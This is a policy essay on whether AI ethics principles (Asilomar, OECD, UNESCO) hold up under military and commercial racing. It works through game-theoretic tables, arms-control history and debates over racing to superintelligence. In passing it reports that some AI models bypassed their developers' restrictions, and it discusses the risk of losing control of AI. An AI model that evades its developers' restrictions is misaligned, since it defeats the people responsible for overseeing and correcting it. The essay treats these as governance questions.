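# Can international AI ethics principles survive military and commercial competition?

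## What the principles say and what competition means here

AI principles are published statements of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups have issued many of them since 2017, and most have no legal force. Nearly all include safety, fairness, some form of human control, and accountability, meaning that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what a system does. The same governments and companies compete for military advantage, markets and technical leadership. "Competitive pressure" here means the loss that a government or company expects if it keeps a principle while its rivals ignore it.

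### The Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO texts

The earliest of the three best-known international texts came from researchers, not states. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short items, several of which bear directly on competition. Number 5 states that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Number 16 states that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Number 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." (An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.) Number 23 reserves superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, for the benefit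 of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The list has 5,720 signatures, all from individuals, and is not binding. California has since passed a resolution supporting it, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

AI researchers saw a difficulty with principle 18 within weeks. Conn (2017) asked several of them about it for *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Dan Weld of the University of Washington objected that the principle had no "operational form". He pointed out that a race takes at least two sides, so each can blame the other while describing its own new weapons as merely more accurate. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that countries should avoid such a race but thought it much harder to say whether they can.

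Governments followed on 22 May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD later counted 47 adherents. China and Russia are not OECD members, but both belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text.

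The five OECD principles cover:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

None of the principles mentions weapons or armed forces. The OECD revised the text in November 2023 to update its definition of an AI system, and again on 3 May 2024. The 2024 version added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. An OECD Decision binds every member that does not abstain, but this text is a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as "not legally binding". It is a political commitment, and adherents are expected to do their best to follow it. The drafters also hoped that competition would help, and the preamble refers to turning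 trustworthiness into a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted on 23 November 2021, has the widest membership. All 193 member states backed it, including China and the United Kingdom, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not then a member. It rejoined about two years before the State Department announced in July 2025 that the country would leave again, complaining of "divisive social and cultural causes" (Michigan Public, 2025). The United States remains a full member until its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

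The UNESCO text goes further in substance than the OECD one. It rules out AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their conduct) and for mass surveillance, and it provides that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also provides that developers from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when exporting to countries that have none. But UNESCO's members apply all of this "on a voluntary basis" and monitor themselves, and the text covers AI only so far as it falls within the agency's mandate. The sentence about life and death decisions is therefore not a rule on weapons, which states discuss elsewhere, chiefly in Geneva.

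### Principles, pledges, norms and laws

People who write about AI policy tend to use "principle", "commitment" and "norm" interchangeably. The political scientist Martha Finnemore distinguishes them in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017), and her distinctions also work well for AI. A principle sets out a goal or vision and often does not specify who must do what. A norm is an expectation, shared within a group, about how certain kinds of actors should behave. Announcing a norm does not create it. In her example, American complaints about commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm against it; one began to form only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on. People can also feel bound by a norm they dislike, such as wearing a necktie.

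A voluntary pledge is a promise of particular conduct by a named government or company that no court can enforce. Examples include the 2015 agreement between the United States and China on cyber espionage for commercial advantage and the safety policies of AI companies. A binding rule is a law or a treaty obligation, which a court or the other parties can invoke. But a binding rule does not guarantee obedience. Saudi Arabia has signed the UN convention on discrimination against women, as Finnemore notes, and states attach reservations to treaties to avoid being held to them.

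Principles are the easiest of these to agree on because, according to Finnemore, they allow "some fudging about behavioral obligations". She adds that drafters often put them in the passive voice. The Asilomar sentence on arms races and UNESCO's on social scoring and surveillance are both passive, and neither names anyone who must refrain from anything. Asilomar's principle 5 names an actor, the teams developing AI, but leaves open what counts as cutting a corner. The OECD's accountability principle gives "AI actors" duties that depend on their role, the context and the state of the art. By her standard, most of what the three texts contain is not yet a norm, regardless of how many governments have signed.

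In the least demanding sense, a principle "survives" competition if governments and firms keep signing and citing it. The OECD principles meet this test, having gained five adherents. But a state can endorse a text without changing its behaviour. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes "norm signalling", in which a state displays its adherence for the sake of reputation or a seat at the table and changes nothing else. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) observed that the countries adopting UNESCO's text included some known to use AI for the very surveillance it rules out. Withdrawal can also be weak evidence of a state's view of AI principles. The American complaint against UNESCO, for example, was about the agency's social and cultural causes in general.

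A more demanding sense is that actors obey the principles even when they could gain by breaking them. A company that delays a profitable product to finish its safety tests would count, but an army that doesn't fire autonomous weapons because it has none would not. Such cases are hard to find and harder to confirm, because outsiders seldom see the option that the actor turned down. Sweijs and Romansky list verifiability, meaning that actors can check whether others comply, among the conditions that help a norm spread, and they name military secrecy as an obstacle to verification.

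Lastly, a rule can keep shaping choices after someone breaks it, just as a norm against murder can persist even though murders happen. Signs of this are that violators hide or excuse what they did, others object, and the rule still influences later decisions. In Finnemore's example, over the twentieth century states stopped recognising territory taken by force, and Russia's seizure of Crimea put that norm in doubt without settling whether it was finished. An excuse shows that a state expects an audience to care, but alone it is poor evidence that the rule will affect what the state does next time, since Sweijs and Romansky also describe states that violate a norm outright while presenting their conduct as faithful to its values.

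The tests do not apply equally to every instrument. A vague principle can hardly fail the test of whether parties obey it against their own interests, because nobody can say what disobeying it would look like. It survives through endorsements, or through the more specific rules that legislators and engineers derive from it. A pledge specifies conduct, so others can see whether it is kept, broken or quietly rewritten. If a company rewrites its pledge, the original promise has not survived, even though a document with the same title remains. A norm can survive many breaches, but it ends when people stop commenting on them. A treaty may remain legally in force long after its parties have stopped complying.

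### Three kinds of competition

Militaries compete for the ability to win or deter wars, partly through secrecy, and falling behind could mean defeat. The Pentagon's budget request for 2017, which it made in late 2015, included between $12 billion and $15 billion for autonomous weapons and AI. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said the aim was to keep an edge over China and Russia. He also said, as Conn recounts, that he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain".

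Companies compete for customers, capital and skilled staff. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes a remark Elon Musk made that year: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." In the same article, the psychologist Joshua Greene describes cutting corners as putting the public at risk for private gain. But companies also depend on buyers, employees and regulators, who can punish carelessness or reward care. John Havens, of the engineering society IEEE, argued to Conn that firms that take safety standards seriously find new ways to build trust. Where these groups reward a careful firm, rivals may raise their standards to match it, creating a race to the top.

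Governments compete to attract industry by offering lighter regulation. Each may fear that strict rules will drive developers and data centres abroad, and if all of them loosen their rules for that reason, the result is a race to the bottom. In the second half of the OECD text, governments undertake to promote compatible rules across jurisdictions. This is a partial answer, because compatible rules would reduce the advantage of having the laxest ones. But the same section also commits governments to reviewing their rules to encourage innovation and competition, and a minister under pressure could cite either passage.

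These contests overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, races between companies backed by states, and races between states. In its simulation games, races between companies alone appeared especially when states gave companies wide autonomy and ignored the risks. Rules have to fit the actual competitors. If the race to build human-level AI is mainly between companies based in the United States, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) maintains, a treaty with China would leave much of it unaffected.

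### Two games and the security dilemma

Game theorists represent such contests as tables. Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the tables below shows A's result and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each is to race alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
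|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back changes nothing unless something else lowers the payoff for breaking it.

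In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the best outcome for each is mutual restraint:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3s and 4s have changed places. A still does better to race if B races, but now does better to hold back if B holds back. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by switching alone. In one both hold back, and in the other both race. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose the numbers are amounts and *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back then yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to six in seven. Two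 players who both want restraint can still race because neither is sure enough of the other. Verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, matters so much in this game because it raises *p*, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing is better at every value of *p*.

The same two players, with the same technology, may face either game, depending on how dangerous racing is or how dangerous they believe it to be. Suppose that in the first table, racing by either side brings a risk of accidents that lowers both sides' payoffs by an average of *d*. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, while racing alone is worth 4 − *d*. As long as *d* is below 1, racing alone remains the best outcome and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Once *d* passes 1, mutual restraint is best, but racing still beats holding back against a racing rival, by 2 − *d* to 1 − *d*,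 so the game becomes an assurance game. The players' beliefs may also differ. If A thinks the danger is small and B thinks it is large, A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will race too.

Much of the argument over advanced AI is about which table applies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon chose the first for the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the second applies to superintelligence because the dangers outweigh what a winner could gain. Roussel and colleagues, summarising their 2026 paper in *The Selfish Moratorium*, argue that racing is not always the better choice and that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under identifiable conditions. They treat whether those conditions hold now as a separate question.

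The security dilemma explains why expectations go wrong even between states that mean each other no harm. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. With no authority above them, states take steps to protect themselves that tend to make others less safe. The others respond in kind, which the first state takes as confirmation of its fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* sums up the argument that this process can lead states with compatible goals into competition and even war. For example, a state might add AI to its air defences to react faster to an attack. A neighbour cannot inspect the software, and may fear that the defences would protect the state if it struck first. Jervis did not think this outcome was inevitable. He argued that even in a prisoner's dilemma, states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little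 harm, when exploiting others gains them little, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

Talk of a race can intensify competition, as weapons can. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) identified fear of falling behind, among the United States, China and Europe, as a main motive for AI research, and warned that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is real or only a story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race.

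Writers take four main views on whether shared principles can hold. The first is that principles fail under competition, because each actor does better by breaking them whatever its rivals do. The second is that rivals will keep rules that benefit them both, as long as each is confident that the other will too. The third is that norms change what states and firms want, and so change the payoffs from keeping or breaking the principles. The fourth is that people overstate the influence of both the race and the principles, and that most of what governments and companies do about AI has other causes.

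## The view that competition defeats shared principles

People who hold this view seldom accuse governments or companies of bad faith. They argue that competition will make a minister act against the principles he signs, even though he may sincerely want them. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

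### From relative advantage to planning for defection

The argument starts from the premise that AI capability is valuable only relative to what rivals have. A company with an excellent model still loses customers to a competitor with a better one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

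Proponents of this view also claim that the loser might never catch up. Once AI systems do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, so a small lead could widen very quickly. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind could mean being "permanently left behind". He expects the leader to be able to find and destroy even hidden nuclear submarines, which would remove the deterrent that protects weaker nuclear states today. He also fears that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would never again face a coup. The argument depends largely on the lead being irreversible, because otherwise a state could hold back, wait for proof that its rival had cheated, and then catch up. This claim is disputed. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent attack on nuclear forces, and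 other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead.

Rivals also struggle to tell whether the other side is holding back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which inspectors can verify, with advanced AI, which companies develop inside commercial data centres. Secrecy matters more when cheating can bring a faster advantage. In the arms control of the 1980s, as Aschenbrenner describes it, Washington and Moscow each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have changed little. Had both disarmed almost completely, the first to rearm could have overwhelmed the other. He likens AI to near-total disarmament because a few months of secret work might decide the contest.

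Finally, no authority enforces promises between states. Within a country, a legislature can hold every company to the same rule. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relied on this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried that companies would save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping to make biological weapons, and thought that governments might have to act. But no legislature stands above the United States and China. If companies in democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would keep going, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could make them stop. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes and attacks. (Amodei has since changed position: *Agreements Have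 a Clock* (2026) cites his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.)

If all this is right, a prudent government assumes that its rivals will race, and races too. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, drew this conclusion in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "therefore speed wins".

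### Those who conclude that their own side should win

Aschenbrenner thinks that hopes for a safety treaty are "fanciful". In his view, governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. He wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to get about two years ahead. It could then use part of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment to check that people could still control the systems. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He cites as a precedent the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he thinks rests on American power. Shared principles would survive under this plan as terms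 set by the winning side.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, similarly urges the "Free World" both to win the race and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. American officials have put more weight on winning. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration declared that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Hegseth told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that his side can slow down without falling behind, but Hegseth's schedule would leave an army little time to slow down.

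The administration has since become more cautious, as Michael Klare reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, and a memorandum four days later required rigorous testing of AI for national security. Klare attributes the change partly to models that had bypassed their developers' restrictions, and partly to an Anthropic model's skill at finding flaws in software. This counts against the view that fear of rivals alone determines policy, since fear of the technology also changed it. But both directives aim to speed up adoption, and neither depends on a promise from another country.

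Chip sales are a further difficulty for the argument, because governments have not behaved as consistently as it predicts. Officials who believed that a lost lead could never be recovered would be unlikely to help a rival catch up, yet the administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei opposed such sales in his January essay, writing that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of how the 2024 forecasts have fared, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and counts the looser export controls among the misses.

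### Those who conclude that catastrophe is likely

Other writers largely accept this account of the incentives but don't find the prospect of winning reassuring. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect the investment to lose money. They do so because only the winner gets the prize, and each firm would rather gamble than concede. The remedies the paper proposes all come from outside the race. Legal liability would make an unsafe release more expensive, and an agreement to share the winnings would make coming second less ruinous.

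Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain how rivalry drives safety spending down. In their model, a firm uses *L* AI agents and chooses a budget *B* for checking their work. It tries to minimise

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

Here *C*(*B*) is the cost of checking, *s* is the share of the work that people can verify, which rises with *B*, and *τ* measures how well the agents' goals match human intentions. The important term is *ℓ*, the loss the firm itself bears from failures nobody caught, through lawsuits, insurance or damage to its reputation. If *ℓ* is zero, everything after the plus sign is zero, so the firm checks as little as it can and other people bear the harm.

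Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that governments care more about staying ahead of a rival than about being safe, because defeat looks immediate and misaligned AI looks like a problem for later. Each government therefore cuts safety work to the minimum and deploys systems faster than anyone can make them safe. Catalini and colleagues do not consider this outcome inevitable, and recommend liability rules, insurance and public investment in ways of checking AI.

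Such remedies are easier to imagine for firms than for states, because a court can raise *ℓ* for a company but not for the Chinese or American army. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that the mistrust driving the race also blocks the verification that might end it. Even Amodei, who is more hopeful than most of this group, called the situation a "trap" in January. In a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wrote that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

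### How governments and companies hollow out a principle

On this view, few governments will ever renounce a principle outright, because doing so offends allies and voters. Most will instead keep the wording and reinterpret it to require less, which attracts little notice.

One method is to narrow a definition. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* summarises the legal scholar Mark Tsagas's argument that states resist a broad definition of autonomous weapons because it might restrict their armies. A government that calls a weapon autonomous only when no human could possibly intervene can support a ban and give up almost nothing. Hegseth's strategy kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but redefined it to mean models free of ideological "tuning" and of any supplier's restrictions on lawful military use, and it required officials to bring all existing AI guidance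 into line. The June 2026 memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans, so it does not restrict surveillance that is both legal and authorised by officials.

Governments make exceptions to their principles in emergencies. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore set aside any AI principle that the department had adopted only as policy. Wartime exceptions normally end with the war, but this one is based on a race with no foreseeable end.

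A third way is to make restraint conditional on what rivals do. A company might promise to withhold a dangerous model unless a competitor has released something similar. If every company adopts this condition, one reckless release frees them all from their promises. Among states that cannot inspect each other, merely suspecting that a rival has abandoned restraint may be enough. Amodei's January essay had a milder version of this condition. He treated mass surveillance of a country's own people as a clear red line, but found fully autonomous weapons "harder lines to draw" because democracies might need them for defence, a need that depends on what their adversaries build.

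A safeguard can also remain in place but stop working. Tsagas warns that operators who come to trust an AI system may approve its recommendations almost automatically. An army could then truthfully report that a human had approved every strike, even if operators had barely reviewed them.

Some of these changes have causes other than competition. Hegseth's objection to ideological "tuning", for example, comes from American domestic politics and would make sense without a foreign rival. A weakened principle therefore supports this view only weakly without evidence that fear of a competitor caused the change.

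### Whether losing is worse than racing

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that losing the lead is worse than the danger both sides create by racing. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing cuts a state's chance of defeat from 50% to 20% but raises the chance that AI escapes everyone's control from 5% to 20%. Because racing lowers the risk of defeat by 30 percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by 15, it makes sense only if defeat would be more than half as bad as loss of control. Someone who expects defeat to mean permanent dictatorship might accept that trade, but someone who expects another Cold War would not.

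*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* disputes both halves of the calculation. Racing may not prevent defeat, since at most one side can win and that side may not be the United States. It may also start a war, because a state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. The paper also objects that his plan requires China not to respond while America pulls ahead. The plan further requires an American government that would use its lead to improve safety, and the paper doubts that the current one would. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

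Officials may also run the risk even when they understand it. The same paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that leaders would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

Those who want their side to win reply that critics compare racing with a safe world that is unavailable. If China continues regardless, they argue, American restraint removes little of the danger and leaves a government that may be less careful in control at the decisive moments. In the invented example, holding back might then leave a 15% chance of losing control instead of 5%. Racing would add only 5 percentage points to that chance, and would make sense if defeat were more than one sixth as bad as losing control. The critics concede part of this argument, accepting that the least cautious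 developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

The reply is a sound argument against unilateral restraint only if the rival is racing, and there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. It also fails as general advice, because China can reason the same way and the two countries cannot both be two years ahead. If both try, they produce the close race that Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous outcome.

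The reply counts against mutual restraint only if no agreement could be reliable enough. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, because a race to superintelligence would be so much worse for both sides than cooperation. Aschenbrenner believes that high stakes make agreements less reliable, because they increase the temptation to cheat. Who is right depends largely on whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built, since cheating would gain it nothing if it couldn't.

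## The view that rivals keep rules that serve them both

Enemies can share interests without trusting each other, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay that first appeared in 1960. Moscow and Washington both wanted to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, a panic or a third country's provocation. Both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage, because that advantage made war more likely, whichever side held it. Schelling thought open distrust might even help, because governments that pretended to trust each other would find it harder to see which interests they shared.

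People who take this view of AI accept that nobody enforces promises between governments, but think some shared rules can survive anyway. Each side may keep a rule because it expects the other to abandon the rule if it doesn't.

### Restraint without trust

Schelling's example was nuclear testing. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing, except perhaps for tests that were easy to hide, although they had signed nothing and had no right to inspect each other. Each was passing up the chance to develop better weapons, but knew that the other was too, and that the other would probably resume testing if it did. Schelling counted this as arms control because the main sanction behind a signed treaty is also the expectation that if one side breaks it, the other will too. He admitted that the arrangement might not last. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing,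 and the United States followed within weeks.

The threat of retaliation can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. In the version given earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A side that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If a payoff in the next round counts *δ* times as much as one now, the later losses add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so holding back is at least as good as racing when *δ* is at least one half.

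But *δ* is low if there may be no next round, which would happen if one side gained the irreversible lead that Aschenbrenner expects. For superintelligence, supporters of this view therefore need another reason for rivals not to cheat, and they point to the danger of the technology itself.

Rivals also need to agree on what counts as cheating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained why some stopping places hold better than others. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can hold firm at 50%, but if he retreats to 49% the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river for the same reason. Such points work because they are conspicuous, whether or not they are fair. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling applied this to poison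 gas in the Second World War. "No gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom.

A similar line separates nuclear from conventional weapons, as Schelling recounted in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, yet governments still treated even the smallest nuclear weapons as different in kind. In the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, but they spent heavily on conventional bombers that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling saw this spending as a tacit response to NATO's conventional build-up, and as real arms control.

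Schelling also allowed that luck might explain part of the record, and that officials can weaken a limit over time. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the nuclear distinction false and wanted to remove the taboo. Fear of retaliation in kind does not easily explain why the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, which had none. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues more broadly that Schelling's economics and his American Cold War outlook led him to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. That criticism does less to undermine his evidence on gas, but it suggests that a limit one government finds obvious may seem arbitrary to another.

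### When arms control succeeds

A few striking cases cannot show how often rivals keep such rules. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre examine a long record of successes and failures to find the conditions under which arms control works. They ask whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they could keep one (feasibility).

Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and its perceived horror, which includes the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians and its tendency to destabilise. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else does the same job. States are more likely to give up a horrible weapon when their armies have a substitute. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer study by Scharre and Lamberth for the Center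 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the ban on blinding lasers, which still permits lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily.

Feasibility has four parts:

- clarity, since outright bans have survived war better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances
- the ability to comply, including by avoiding accidents (restraint over bombing cities collapsed in 1940 after German crews hit London by mistake)
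- detectability, through inspection or a state's own intelligence
- the number of states whose agreement is necessary, with fewer being better

According to Lamberth and Scharre, legal status seems to matter little. They put more weight on reciprocity, citing James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." The fear that sustains a rule can therefore also destroy it after one breach. A weakness of the framework is that military value is hard to measure separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. When an army refuses to give up a weapon, observers tend to conclude that it was valuable.

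### Nuclear launch and weapons that target people

These factors give very different results for two proposed AI rules, one requiring a human decision before any nuclear launch and the other banning autonomous weapons that target people.

A state gives up little military value by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch. A machine might respond a few minutes faster, but if it launched on a false alarm, it could bring about the destruction of the country it was meant to protect. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and so wants automatic retaliation. A state gives up more by accepting the ban on autonomous weapons, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, while a drone that chooses its own targets needs no link.

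An accidental nuclear war would be horrific for the state whose software failed as well as for its enemy. Autonomous weapons horrify many people too, but the army using them doesn't suffer from them, at least until its enemy has them. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that belief in AI's superhuman precision, even if unfounded, could make some uses seem less dangerous than they are.

The rule "a human must decide to launch" is almost as clear as "no gas", although a leader with a few minutes and a machine's recommendation may be deciding only in name. The weapons ban needs a definition of autonomy, and some weapons will be borderline cases, such as a missile that picks out a soldier after an operator aims it at a trench. The ban is also easier to breach by accident. A drone designed to attack vehicles might hit a person, and the enemy might treat that as permission to retaliate.

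Violations of either rule would be hard to detect. Outsiders cannot see what software a weapon runs, and a state could install a forbidden version after inspectors leave. Inspections may also expose military secrets. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could tell whether a state was limiting AI in nuclear command. For drones, they suggest banning every small armed model regardless of its software, because size and payload are visible. But that ban would be harder for armies to accept, because they would also lose their remotely piloted models.

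As for numbers, nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas almost any state, and many armed groups, can put software on a cheap drone.

The nuclear rule looks much more durable, even though rivals could hardly check compliance. Detection matters most when a state can gain by cheating in secret, but a government that secretly let a machine decide whether to launch would endanger itself. The weapons ban is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since each army would most like to be the only one with the weapon. Acting early might help, because states find it easier to renounce weapons that their forces do not yet rely on. However, CNAS cautions that armies may not want to renounce something before they know its value.

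### Self-interest and superintelligence

Neither rule would slow the race to build the most capable AI, in which a state might hope to win everything by cheating. Two papers argue that restraint can serve a state's interest even in that race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racers' own assumptions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The racers assume that it could arrive soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or probably will. These assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then changes the payoffs in three steps:

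| One side's payoff when | Racers' view | Counting the dangers of a race | Doubting a decisive win | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| it holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this argument, a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, because solving alignment would still leave the risks of misuse and preventive war. Much safety research is also useful only if developers can stop when a test goes badly, which is difficult in a race. A decisive win is doubtful because it might require a very large lead, which theft or sabotage could erode. The final step adds the benefits of joint safety work and enforceable rules, which make the game an assurance game. Taken literally, the numbers in the last column make holding back the better choice if the chance that the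 rival will too is above one in three, though the paper presents only the order of the numbers as reliable.

That order depends on the final step, because mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3 before it. The increase to 5 assumes that governments could verify and enforce an agreement, which the racers deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Lowering the payoff for racing alone, as in the earlier example with *d*, would give the same result without that assumption.

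The paper takes no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. States could also try deterrence, threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this could buy time but might lead to war, especially if missiles became the only way to stop a well-defended project.

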